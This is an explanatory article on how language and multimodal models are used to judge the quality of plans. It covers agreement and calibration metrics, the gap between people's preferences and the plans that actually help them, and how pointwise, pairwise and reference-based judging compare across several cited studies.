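# Using language models and multimodal models to judge the quality of plans

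## What a model judge of plans does and how its scores are checked

A plan is an ordered list of steps for getting from a starting situation to a stated goal. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a language model writes for an agent in a simulated household. To put a clean mug in the coffee machine, the plan is to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in. Itineraries, how-to instructions, research proposals and the step lists that software agents write before acting are also plans.

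A judge is a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare plans. A multimodal judge also takes images or video as input, such as a photograph of a kitchen. Some judges score one plan at a time on a fixed scale, and others pick the better of two.

Researchers use models to judge plans mostly because the alternatives are too slow or expensive. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), a team from Meta and several universities, needed to grade plans for thousands of research goals. Carrying out the experiments would have been slow and expensive, and they add that learning by real-world trial and error raises ethical problems in medicine. Human grading was also slow. Their one expert study took 225 hours and covered only machine learning goals. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Snowflake, a data-platform company, faced the same problem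 with software agents. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, they built a set of specialised judges, one of which scores the agent's plan.

A robot told to move all objects to a basket can take them in any order, so a program that compares its actions with a single stored answer will reject correct plans that use a different order. *ALRM* (2026), a study of robot arms controlled by language models, therefore had three models vote on a score from 0 to 2 for each action sequence.

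Model judging took hold in 2023, in work on text other than plans. The MT-Bench study used GPT-4 and other strong models to grade chat assistants' answers to open-ended questions. G-Eval had GPT-4 grade generated text, such as summaries, by following written criteria and filling in a form. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that the MT-Bench study found substantial agreement with human preferences but also systematic biases, and that G-Eval came closer to human ratings than earlier automatic measures had. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review, points out that the early studies justified model judges mainly by showing that their scores correlate with human ones. The worked example below shows that correlation is a weaker test than it sounds.

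### One judgement from start to finish

The plan-quality judge of Oota and colleagues is a good example to follow because they print its whole prompt. The judge receives the user's goal, the tools available when the agent wrote the plan, and the plan. The researchers deliberately withhold what happened when the agent acted, because they want to know whether the plan was a good strategy when it was written, and a lucky or unlucky run would influence the judgment.

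The judge first copies out the plan, or reports that it cannot find one. It then works through six criteria:

- whether the plan covers every important part of the goal
- whether it picks suitable tools
- whether those tools can do what the plan wants from them
- whether the steps are clear and in a sensible order
- whether the plan uses information already at hand
- whether it is efficient

The judge then lists the plan's flaws, tying them to particular steps where possible, and gives the plan a single score from 0 to 3. A plan scores 3 if it is feasible and efficient and has no necessary step missing, and 0 if it does not meaningfully address the goal or cannot work.

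Without its fourth step, washing the mug, the mug plan would put a dirty mug into the machine. The judge should detect this gap under goal coverage, but the right score is less obvious. The prompt allows a 2 for "small omissions", a 1 for "substantial omissions" and a 0 where "critical steps are missing", and a reasonable reader could put the missing wash under any of these. The judge has to choose, and two models may choose differently. Oota and colleagues take care over this by using two judges, so that no model judges its own plans, and by not pooling the two judges' scores.

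Some judges also receive a reference plan, meaning a plan known to be good, or a picture of the scene. *Robobench* (2025), which tests multimodal models as robot planners, gives its judge both. The judge scores each plan from 0 to 10 on how closely it matches the reference actions and, separately, on how far it would get if a robot carried it out.

### Three questions that one score can blur

A single score can mix up whether a plan would work, whether it is well written, and whether people would prefer it. A plan can do well on one of these and badly on another.

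In one task from *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a test built on 307 household tasks, GPT-5 had to fix the damaged wiring of a table lamp under constraints on which tools it could use. It produced eight clear, careful steps, including unplugging the lamp, finding the damage, covering the plug with a bag, writing a warning on the bag, coiling the cord, boxing the lamp and putting it on a high shelf. The plan was safe but didn't repair the lamp, and the three model judges gave it an average of 1.33 out of 5 for effectiveness.

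The judges caught the failure because they scored effectiveness separately. Liu and colleagues require at least 4 on each of four dimensions (feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety) before a plan passes. If they had required an average of at least 4 instead, the lamp plan would have passed with 4.08, assuming full marks on the other three dimensions.

Whether a plan would work is also the hardest of the three for a model to judge. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a paper on planning in a formal language, warns that a judge which cannot solve the task itself may be unable to tell a correct solution from a wrong one. A sound verifier, a program that accepts a plan only if it provably reaches the goal, is better for tasks with exact rules, but household and research plans rarely have such rules. Liu and colleagues compared their judges'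 scores with those of human annotators on eight dimensions. The scores were identical in at least 60% of cases on every dimension except physical plausibility and effectiveness, the two that bear most directly on whether a plan would work.

Expert preferences are easier to collect than experimental results. In the study by Goel and colleagues, experts preferred a specially trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. This is good evidence of what experts like when they read a plan, but nobody ran the experiments, and the preferred plans may not be more useful.

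One remedy is to ask the judge about each criterion separately and control what it sees each time. *TGPO* (2026), a method for training robot planners, uses four such queries. For goal achievement, the judge sees the instruction and the final state of the room, and for completeness it sees the instruction and the plan. Combining the four scores into a weighted total partly hides the differences between them again. Goal achievement has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other three scores has a weight of 0.2, so a robot that misses its goal entirely could still receive up to 60% of the maximum score.

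### Following the instructions and meeting the constraints

Constraint satisfaction, a property of the plan, is easy to confuse with prompt adherence, a property of the judge. A plan satisfies its constraints if it respects what the user asked for and what the situation allows. If there is no iron in the house and the user dislikes hot tools, a plan for smoothing a suit with an iron fails on both counts. Prompt adherence is how closely the judge's scores follow the criteria in its instructions rather than its own general preferences. If the instructions cover only these two constraints and the judge also takes marks off for curt wording, its prompt adherence is poor, regardless of the plan's quality.

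Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models often applied their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and conflated separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Those experiments covered generated text in general, so they don't show how large the problem is for plans.

### Measuring a judge against people

To check a judge's scores, researchers usually compare them with people's ratings of the same plans. The result depends heavily on which measure of agreement they use. The following invented example has five plans, each scored from 1 to 5.

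| Plan | People | Judge | Judge minus people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts the plans in the same order as people do. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, replaces each score with its rank, gives tied items the average of the ranks they share, and computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

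ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here rᵢ is the human rank of plan i, sᵢ is the judge's rank, and r̄ and s̄ are the averages. People's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge's are 2, 2, 2, 4.5, 4.5, so ρ = 7.5 / √(10 × 7.5), or about 0.87. Many papers would report that as a good result, and in one sense it is, since the judge never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

Mean absolute error measures the typical distance between the scores, and signed bias keeps the direction:

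MAE = (1/n) Σ|Jᵢ − Hᵢ|  and  bias = (1/n) Σ(Jᵢ − Hᵢ)

where Jᵢ is the judge's score for plan i and Hᵢ the human one. Both come to 1.4 in the example, because every error points upwards. The worst plan of the five gets a 4. Someone choosing among the plans would be fairly well served by this judge, while someone deciding whether plan A is good enough to carry out would be badly misled.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark trivia answers from nine other models. One small judge, Mistral 7B, agreed only moderately with people on individual answers but ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (ρ = 0.98).

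Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and people give the same verdict. In the example, they match only on plan E, so raw agreement is 20%. Many studies report no other measure. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), for instance, reports 43 matches in 50 (86%) for its final check on the runs of web-browsing agents. But raw agreement can be high even when a judge can't tell good plans from bad ones. If 90 of 100 plans are good, a judge that passes every plan agrees with people 90% of the time but catches none of the bad plans.

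Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. C is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items that people put in the category times the share that the judge puts there. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ is 0 for both the judge that passes everything (A = C = 0.9) and the five-plan judge (A = C = 0.2). Plain kappa counts small and large disagreements equally, so it penalizes small ones too heavily on long scales and is better suited to verdicts such as pass and fail.

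Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's π, which has the same form as kappa but computes C from the two raters' pooled verdicts. They object that kappa does not fully penalize a judge for passing more items than people do, when that difference is part of what one wants to catch. With a pass mark of 4 in the example, people pass D and E and the judge passes all five, so kappa is 0 and π is −0.43.

Each of these figures needs to be compared with how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which did not deal with plans, found an average kappa of 0.80 between pairs of human annotators. Oota and colleagues had two people decide whether an agent's actions had kept to its plan. The two agreed on 71% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.35. A simple rule-based checker had a kappa of 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with each person about as well as they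 agreed with each other, though its scores would have looked very poor compared with 0.80.

The false positive rate is the measure to watch when a bad plan could do damage. It is the share of bad plans that the judge passes:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

FP is the number of bad plans that the judge passes, and TN is the number of bad plans that it rejects. With the pass mark at 4, the judge passes all three bad plans in the example, so its false positive rate is 100% even though its rank correlation is 0.87. The label "bad" can come from human raters, a sound verifier or a real attempt at the plan. The last two are better evidence of whether a plan works.

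### Calibration and leniency

A judge is calibrated if, for each score it gives, the plans with that score get the same rating from people on average. In the example, the plans that the judge gave a 4 have an average human rating of 2, and those it gave a 5 average 4.5. Its 5s are therefore close to right, but its 4s are far too high. A judge with an average bias of zero can still be miscalibrated, because it can overrate poor plans and underrate good ones by the same amount.

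The five-plan judge is also lenient, meaning it consistently gives higher scores, or passes more plans, than human raters or a correct checker would. Thakur and colleagues estimated how often each judge answers "correct" when it is not tracking the right verdict. The figure was 0.90 for Llama-3 70B, one of the judges closest to people in their study, and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo. JudgeLM leaned toward "incorrect" instead, with a figure of 0.19. These were 2024 models marking answers to trivia questions, and they were given the right answers.

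Running a judge again does not show whether it is lenient, because it can give the same inflated score each time. Tiwari had two small models score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with scores from nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores were on average 23 points higher than the human raters' scores. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times for 92.3% of the answers, and its scores were on average 9.5 points higher.

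## Deciding what a good plan is before asking a model

Researchers often call a judge "aligned with humans" when its scores match human ratings. The phrase means little until they say what the humans did. One person may have checked the plan against rules, another may have followed it, and another may have read it and said whether they liked it. Studies of plans use four standards:

- formal validity: the plan reaches the goal under stated rules, which a sound verifier can check
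- success when carried out: a person, robot or software agent follows the plan and reaches the goal
- expert rating: someone who knows the field reads the plan and scores it
- stated preference: people say which of two plans they would rather follow

A plan can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that planned six everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, and users said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 users who could neither edit the plans nor step in while the assistant worked.

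| Task | Researchers' score | Users who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of users trusted each plan, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, so reading the plans evidently didn't tell people much about which would work. The scores that He et al. gave the plans also disagree with the outcomes. They count trust in the credit card plan as misplaced because the plan scored below 5, but it led to a correct result 78% of the time. They count trust in the trip plan as well placed, but the trip almost always went wrong because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The trip plan would get full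 marks from a judge that copied the researchers' scores but would fail with one that predicted outcomes.

### What each standard leaves out

Formal validity is the clearest standard where it applies. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. The rules state what must be true before each action, so a program can find the exact step at which a plan breaks, such as an instruction to leave room 1 when the robot is in room 3. Someone still has to decide whether a good plan must be the shortest one or only has to reach the goal. The classical planning program in the study returned the shortest route, and a plan with a needless detour would reach the goal but fail that stricter standard.

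The result of carrying out a plan depends on both the plan and whoever carries it out. The currency plan in the table put two transactions into one step. The assistant performed only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. A person with the same plan would probably have made both. Good plans can also fail because of mistakes in carrying them out. In 717 cases where the assistant had a plan with the top score, He and colleagues found 235 wrong results, most of them caused by the assistant filling in a detail wrongly or failing to produce a usable action.

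The plan may also add little to what the agent would have done anyway. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) compared agents on the same tasks with and without a supplied plan, over 1,080 runs. The plans changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points. For the customer service tasks, every estimate was too uncertain to show whether the plan helped or hurt. These plans mainly specified which record to look at first, so a more substantial plan might matter more.

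Both problems bear on a result from Oota and colleagues' plan-quality judge, described in the previous section. The judge's scores were only weakly correlated with task success (at most 0.181 in either direction), so they accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. With DeepSeek-V4 as the agent, the judge gave plans with a sequential pattern an average of 2.84 out of 3, and the agent completed 64% of those tasks, while plans with a search pattern averaged 2.53 and the agent completed 91%. The judge may have misjudged the plans, or the agent may have been better at carrying out one kind than the other. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

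Success also needs to be checked independently of the model's own judgment. *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of simulated robots, measured success by the state of the simulated world because the models sometimes mistook failure for success. It also counted a run as successful if the robot recovered from a mistake along the way, so success did not always mean that the first plan was sound.

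The best evidence on how far expert ratings predict results comes from research ideas, which are less detailed than step-by-step plans. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea written by either an expert or a language model, and other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing who had written the idea. Before anyone did the work, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the models' ideas at 6.00 on average and the experts' ideas at 4.83, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Afterwards, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The fall in the models' scores was statistically significant, but the final difference between the two groups was not.

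Experts can also be lenient. In the study of research plans by Goel and colleagues, annotators tended to mark a criterion as satisfied if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. A judge that matched those marks would be just as lenient.

### Planorama: do people prefer the plans that help them?

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) directly compared preference with results. They built Planorama, a website where 126 users answered 300 questions. Half were multi-step maths problems, and half were trivia questions that require linking several facts. Each question had two plans, which language models had written to differ in detail, length or strategy without giving away the answer.

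Users first saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. Planorama then gave them one of the plans at random and showed it one step at a time beside a calculator or a web search tool. They had 180 seconds to answer. About a third of users skipped the comparison and did about as well as the others, so comparing the plans first doesn't seem to have affected the results. The study collected 4,388 executions and 5,584 comparisons.

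A helpful plan, by the study's definition, lets people answer correctly on the first try and in less time. Simple averages would be misleading here. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because the first attempt would reveal the answer, so one plan might happen to go to stronger users. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. An item in Planorama is a question combined with one of its plans. The chance that user j answers item i correctly is

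P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the user's skill, βᵢ is the item's difficulty, and γᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones.

Suppose that γ is 1 for two plans. Plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and goes to users with a skill of 1, who succeed 62% of the time. Plan B has a difficulty of −0.5 and goes to users with a skill of −1, who succeed 38% of the time. Plan A has the higher raw success rate, but a user of average skill (0) would succeed 38% of the time with plan A and 62% with plan B, so plan B is more helpful. The method can account for this because each user answers about 35 questions on average, and it can estimate the user's skill from those answers.

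A second equation treats speed in the same way. Apart from some rescaling, it predicts the logarithm of the time that a correct answer takes as

log(time) = μ + γᵢ(βᵢ − θⱼ) + random error

where μ is a baseline. Both equations draw on the same underlying difficulty, so a plan earns a lower β by making users more accurate, faster or both. The difficulty of the question itself is also part of β, but it is the same for both plans and drops out when one compares them.

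Balepur and colleagues then tested how often various signals picked the plan that had helped users more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The signals were the users' own majority preference, GPT-4o as a judge, six reward models (models trained to score texts, mostly on human preferences), and the results of a GPT-4o agent that carried out the plans itself.

| Signal | Picks the more helpful plan: maths | Trivia | Picks the plan users preferred: maths | Trivia |
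| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User preference | 52.0% | 55.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 53.3–66.7% | 59.7–66.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's success | 57.3% | 62.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |

No signal reached 63% on helpfulness. GPT-4o would look like a fairly good judge in a study that compared its judgments with preferences, where it agreed about 68% of the time, and a poor one in a study that compared them with results.

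These figures rest on noisy labels. Each plan had only eight or nine executions on average, so the wrong plan must sometimes have been labelled as more helpful, which pulls every signal towards 50%. Another comparison in the study avoids this problem. The website assigned plans at random, so some users got the plan they had picked and others got the one they had passed over. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. This is also evidence against the idea that users know which plan suits them personally, even if their preferences don't predict which plan helps people on average.

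### Why the preferred plans were often the wrong ones

Simple features of the text partly explained which plans users and models preferred. Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. On trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated more words from the question, a preference the models showed on both trivia and maths. Together, five such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences, and 37% (maths) and 58% (trivia) of the variation in the models' preferences. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness on maths and about 5% on trivia. Shorter trivia plans did help users somewhat, but the models favoured longer ones.

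Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. Some flaws appeared only when people used the plans. For a question about the sport played by the Auckland Aces, users preferred a plan that used one search for everything, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the answer. In another pair, users of the first plan had to find Andrew Stanton's "major films", and users of the second had to find his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second plan, but several of those who followed it ended up on the page for *John Carter*. Those who followed the second plan answered correctly 67% of the time, compared with 100% for the first.

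A basketball problem had two correct plans. One used season totals and divided by the number of games at the end, while the other calculated points per game first. Most users chose the first plan. The researchers suggest that it may have been more familiar, but they did not test this explanation separately. Only 30% of those who followed the first plan got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who followed the other.

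The basketball case also shows why checking a plan for errors isn't enough. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most had failed because a person or the agent made a mistake while carrying out a correct step. One user, asked to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica", used six instead of seven. A plan with simpler steps might have prevented such mistakes, even though the original plan was valid.

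The setting was narrow. The questions had single correct answers, the plans averaged about three steps, and the researchers had checked the plans by hand. The same model wrote both plans in a pair, so they were probably close in quality, and people may do much better when one plan is plainly bad. Itineraries and research plans take longer to carry out and often have no single right result, so the 63% figure may not apply to them. The models are also old by now, and newer judges may predict helpfulness better. The finding that users' preferences were a poor guide to their own success doesn't depend on the models.

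### PlannerArena: when people reject the reference plan

Many datasets come with a "ground truth" plan for each task, and researchers often score other plans by how closely they match it. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would choose those plans. In its PlannerArena, five annotators watched the start of an instructional video, read the goal and picked which of two plans they would rather follow, without knowing where either came from. They made 550 comparisons among plans from five model-based planners and the ground truth plans from three datasets.

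The dataset's own plan won 43.6% of its comparisons on COIN and 42.2% on CrossTask, two collections of how-to videos. On EgoExo4D, which has more careful annotations, it won 69.5%. With only about 60 comparisons behind each figure, the first two are not clearly below half, but a ground-truth plan should win much more often than that. The study also ranked the planners by Elo score, a chess-style rating that rises with each win and depends on the opponent's strength. The dataset plans came fifth of six with 952, below a version of the researchers' own planner (992) that was set to choose the plan its scoring model rated worst.

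In one example from the study, the goal is to build floating shelves. The plan from the COIN dataset is "cut shelve", "assemble shelve", "sand shelve", "paint shelve", "cut shelve", "attach shelve". Llama 4 wrote a plan to cut the planks to length, sand the edges, fix the brackets to the wall and screw the shelves on. A judge that rewards similarity to the COIN plan would mark Llama 4's plan down for being different.

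Nobody carried out the plans in PlannerArena, though. Annotators compared plans written as terse labels with plans written in full sentences, and Planorama gives reason to doubt that the plan people prefer is the one that would help them most. PlannerArena shows that the dataset plans are a poor stand-in for human preference, but not that following the preferred plans leads to better results.

### Can people learn to catch a flawed plan?

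If readers trust flawed plans because they read too quickly, involving them more might help. He and colleagues let about half of their participants edit the plans before the assistant used them. Editing slightly raised the faulty currency plan's average score, from 2.0 to about 2.4, but lowered the scores of all three plans that had started at 5. It did not make participants better at telling good plans from flawed ones.

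People do better in a small world with explicit rules. GPT-4o's plans for the robot puzzles were correct half the time, and the 30 participants in the study by Chen, Yang and colleagues judged about three quarters of them correctly. When participants could choose a step from which the model would rewrite its plan, their accuracy was slightly lower and their trust was higher (4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85), but neither difference was statistically significant in such a small group. Written explanations raised accuracy to 88%, but each explanation stated whether the plan was correct and participants read it before judging, so this result is weak evidence of how well they could check a plan themselves.

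*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested exercises meant to slow readers down. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. People who had to name an assumption behind a step accepted flawed work least often, and people who had to imagine a key step failing accepted it most often, but users rated imagining failure as more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, and naming assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which exercise to use, if either.

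### Choosing raters, numbers and when to run the plan

Who rates a plan should depend on what the score is for. Experts should use written criteria to judge whether a plan covers a patient's needs or a laboratory's safety rules, while travellers should judge which of two itineraries travellers would choose. A verifier is better than either group's opinion when exact rules exist, and results are better when the question is whether the plan works. The choice of raters matters even more when the ratings will be used as training data, because a model trained on preferences learns to produce what people like to read.

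The number of raters needed depends on whether the aim is to choose between two particular plans or to test a judge across many. Ten votes are too few to settle a single pair, because even if people had no preference, the votes would split 6–4 or more unevenly about three times in four. Comparing plans by their results takes even more data. If one plan succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, each needs about 90 executions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To test a judge, it is usually better to spread the same total number of ratings or executions over many plans, with a few for each, as Planorama did with eight or nine executions per plan.

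Several raters should still rate some of the plans, because how often the raters agree with each other limits how often a judge can be expected to agree with them. In PlannerArena, three annotators rated a shared set of 90 pairs, and all three chose the same plan in 72% of them.

Running the plan is the better choice when a run is safe, takes little time and money, and has a result that someone can check. Planorama cost about $4,000, and no attempt took longer than three minutes, but the research ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* took around 100 hours each to carry out. When runs take that long, it makes sense to collect opinions on all the plans and carry out a random sample to see how well the opinions predict results. Some runs should have no plan, as in Li and colleagues' study, to show whether the plan contributed anything. The people or models doing the runs should also be the ones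 who will follow the plan in practice. The GPT-4o agent in Planorama had the same plans and similar tools as the users, but choosing between plans by its results identified the one that helped people more only 57% of the time on maths and 63% on trivia.

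## Choosing how the judge scores: one plan, two plans, a reference or a step-by-step check

A judge can score a plan on its own, compare it with another plan, compare it with a reference plan, or check its steps one by one against those of a reference. The choice affects how often bad plans pass, how much the judging costs and, in at least one study, which planner ranks first.

### Scoring one plan at a time

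In pointwise scoring, the judge receives the request, one plan and a scale, and returns a number. This takes one call per plan. Developers can set a pass mark or use the score directly as a training signal for a planner.

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study from the travel company Trip.com, includes a typical prompt of this kind for itineraries. It lists criteria in order of priority, from whether the hotels and trains appear in the supplied data to whether the pace suits the traveller. The judge deducts marks for serious violations, weighs the remaining criteria and returns a number from 0 to 100 without an explanation. An itinerary should get 90–100 if it is accurate, practical and well paced, 50–65 if it has several problems but is still usable, and 0–25 if it is largely unusable.

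One weakness is that the score may not reflect the plan's actual quality, as with the lenient five-plan judge earlier. Another is ties. Claude Opus 4.6 gave both itineraries the same score in about 30% of the study's pairs, even though it had 101 scores to choose from. The wording of the scale may contribute to the ties, because it describes 70–85 and 90–100 but not the scores in between. G-Eval, the 2023 method for grading generated text, reduces ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each.

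### Comparing two plans in both orders

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the request and two plans and names the better one. It doesn't need a stable idea of what an 80 is, and it can't give both plans the same score. Models can favour a plan because of where it appears in the prompt, however, so the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show the judge plan A first and plan B second, and record its choice.
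2. Swap the plans and ask again in a fresh conversation.
3. If it chooses the same plan both times, count a win for that plan.
4. If its choice changes with the order, count a tie.

A judge that always picks the first plan would be right half the time on randomly ordered pairs, which could be mistaken for weak judgment. Running each pair again with the order swapped reveals the bias, because the judge then picks the other plan every time.

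The number of calls needed for pairwise comparison grows quickly with the number of plans. Ten plans make 45 pairs, so comparing all of them in both orders takes 90 calls, while pointwise scoring takes ten. Sorting needs fewer comparisons but assumes consistent choices, and a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranking a longer list in a single prompt takes only one call. In *LLM-SAP* (2023), an early study of planning with language models, the judge agreed with people on 75.7% of pairs but was less accurate on groups of four or more plans. Larger groups are also harder to get right by chance, since a random guess picks the better of two plans half the time and the best of four a quarter of the time.

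A comparison also can't show whether either plan is good enough. A judge comparing two lamp-repair plans will name a winner even if both leave the lamp broken. Qu and colleagues let their human experts answer that neither itinerary was satisfactory, but the model had to choose one. They told it to pick the "clearer and more executable" itinerary when the two were hard to tell apart, so an itinerary can win a close comparison because it is better written.

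### TripScore: three formats on the same itineraries

Qu and colleagues compared pointwise and pairwise judges with a third method that combines fixed rules with a model's scores. They recruited 203 professional travel planners to judge 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. Each expert worked on destinations they knew, and the majority choice became the label. The researchers had already removed itineraries that broke rules on format or common sense, so the experts were comparing feasible plans.

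The combined method first checks feasibility with rules, for example whether an attraction is open at the planned time and whether the traveller is in the right city. An itinerary that passes gets a quality score:

R = S_form + S_com + w₃S_soft + w₄S_pref

S_form and S_com are the results of the format and common-sense checks. S_soft is a weighted average of seven quality measures, and S_pref measures how well the itinerary fits the traveller's preferences. An itinerary that fails the format check scores −3, one that fails the common-sense check scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that passes both starts at 1 + 1 = 2, so an invalid plan never outscores a valid one. Rules calculate most of the quality measures, such as how close together each day's attractions are. A model scores only whether the itinerary includes famous landmarks, whether its attractions are varied and, for free-form requests, whether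 it meets the user's request.

The researchers chose the weights by trying many combinations and keeping the one that agreed best with the experts. The table gives each method's accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, counting a judge's tie as an error. It also gives Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is

τ = (pairs ordered as the experts did − pairs ordered the other way) / all pairs

A τ of 1 is perfect agreement, and random guessing averages 0. A tie adds nothing to either count.

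| Model | Pointwise accuracy | τ | Pairwise accuracy | τ | Combined accuracy | τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 0.09 | 54.5% | 0.08 | 56.5% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 0.17 | 57.8% | 0.16 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 0.19 | 60.1% | 0.20 | 61.2% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6% | 0.17 | 58.2% | 0.16 | 60.3% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 0.06 | 54.5% | 0.08 | 57.8% | 0.16 |

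Almost all of pairwise comparison's large accuracy advantage over pointwise scoring comes from ties in the pointwise scores. If a coin toss settled each tie, Claude's expected pointwise accuracy would rise from 43.2% to about 58.4%, and all five models would come within 1.5 points of their pairwise results. The τ values, which don't count ties as errors, also differ little between the two methods. For these itineraries, comparing two plans directly led to fewer ties but didn't noticeably improve the models' judgment.

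The combined method did best with every model the researchers tried it on, but its lead is small, and Qu and colleagues had fitted its weights to the experts' choices, while the other judges had no such training. When they fitted weights to the same measures with a different standard method, accuracy was 58.2%, the same as Gemini 3 Flash achieved by comparing the itineraries directly. The 95% confidence interval for the combined method's accuracy, 53% to 67%, is wide enough to cover most of the differences in the table.

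GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated most of the itineraries, were the least accurate pairwise judges. They may be biased towards their own itineraries, or they may be worse at judging travel plans in general.

None of these results is far above chance, partly because the experts often disagreed with each other. Two experts gave the same answer 72% of the time, and all three agreed on 59% of pairs. Qu and colleagues adjust for this and estimate that the combined method reaches 82% of the human ceiling. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because their formula assumes three possible answers while the accuracy figures cover only pairs where one itinerary won. A coin toss would be right on half of those pairs, which the same formula converts to 66% of the ceiling.

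The researchers ranked the planning systems in their study twice, once with the rules alone and once with the full method. The two rankings were similar for simple requests with set options (τ = 0.85) but almost uncorrelated for free-form requests, such as a trip on a Harry Potter theme (τ = −0.07). No fixed rule checks whether an itinerary follows such a theme, so a model has to judge it.

Pointwise scores are convenient for training because each plan gets its own reward. Qu and colleagues trained their planner on only the rule-based part of the score, so that it couldn't learn to exploit a model judge's weaknesses. In a live test on Trip.com, users accepted 16.1% of the trained planner's itineraries, compared with 7.35% for the model it replaced. These users were planning real travel, but acceptance still reflects what they preferred before the trip.

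### Giving the judge a reference plan

A judge without a reference has to work out what a good plan needs before it can identify what is missing. A reference supplies much of that information. The judge reads the request, the reference and the new plan, then decides whether the new plan would reach the goal.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tests 12 models on 4,209 planning cases for software agents that use tools, with text, images or video as input. The judge marks a plan correct or incorrect, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and notes which of six kinds of error it contains, such as violating a constraint or calling a tool that doesn't exist.

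The researchers marked 720 answers by hand, 413 as correct and 307 as incorrect, then ran several judges on them. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Bad plans passed | Good plans rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with reference | 92.2% | 14% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.8% | 31% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reference | 89.6% | 14% | 8% |
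| GPT-5, with reference | 88.6% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reference | 78.6% | 37% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reference | 75.1% | 29% | 22% |

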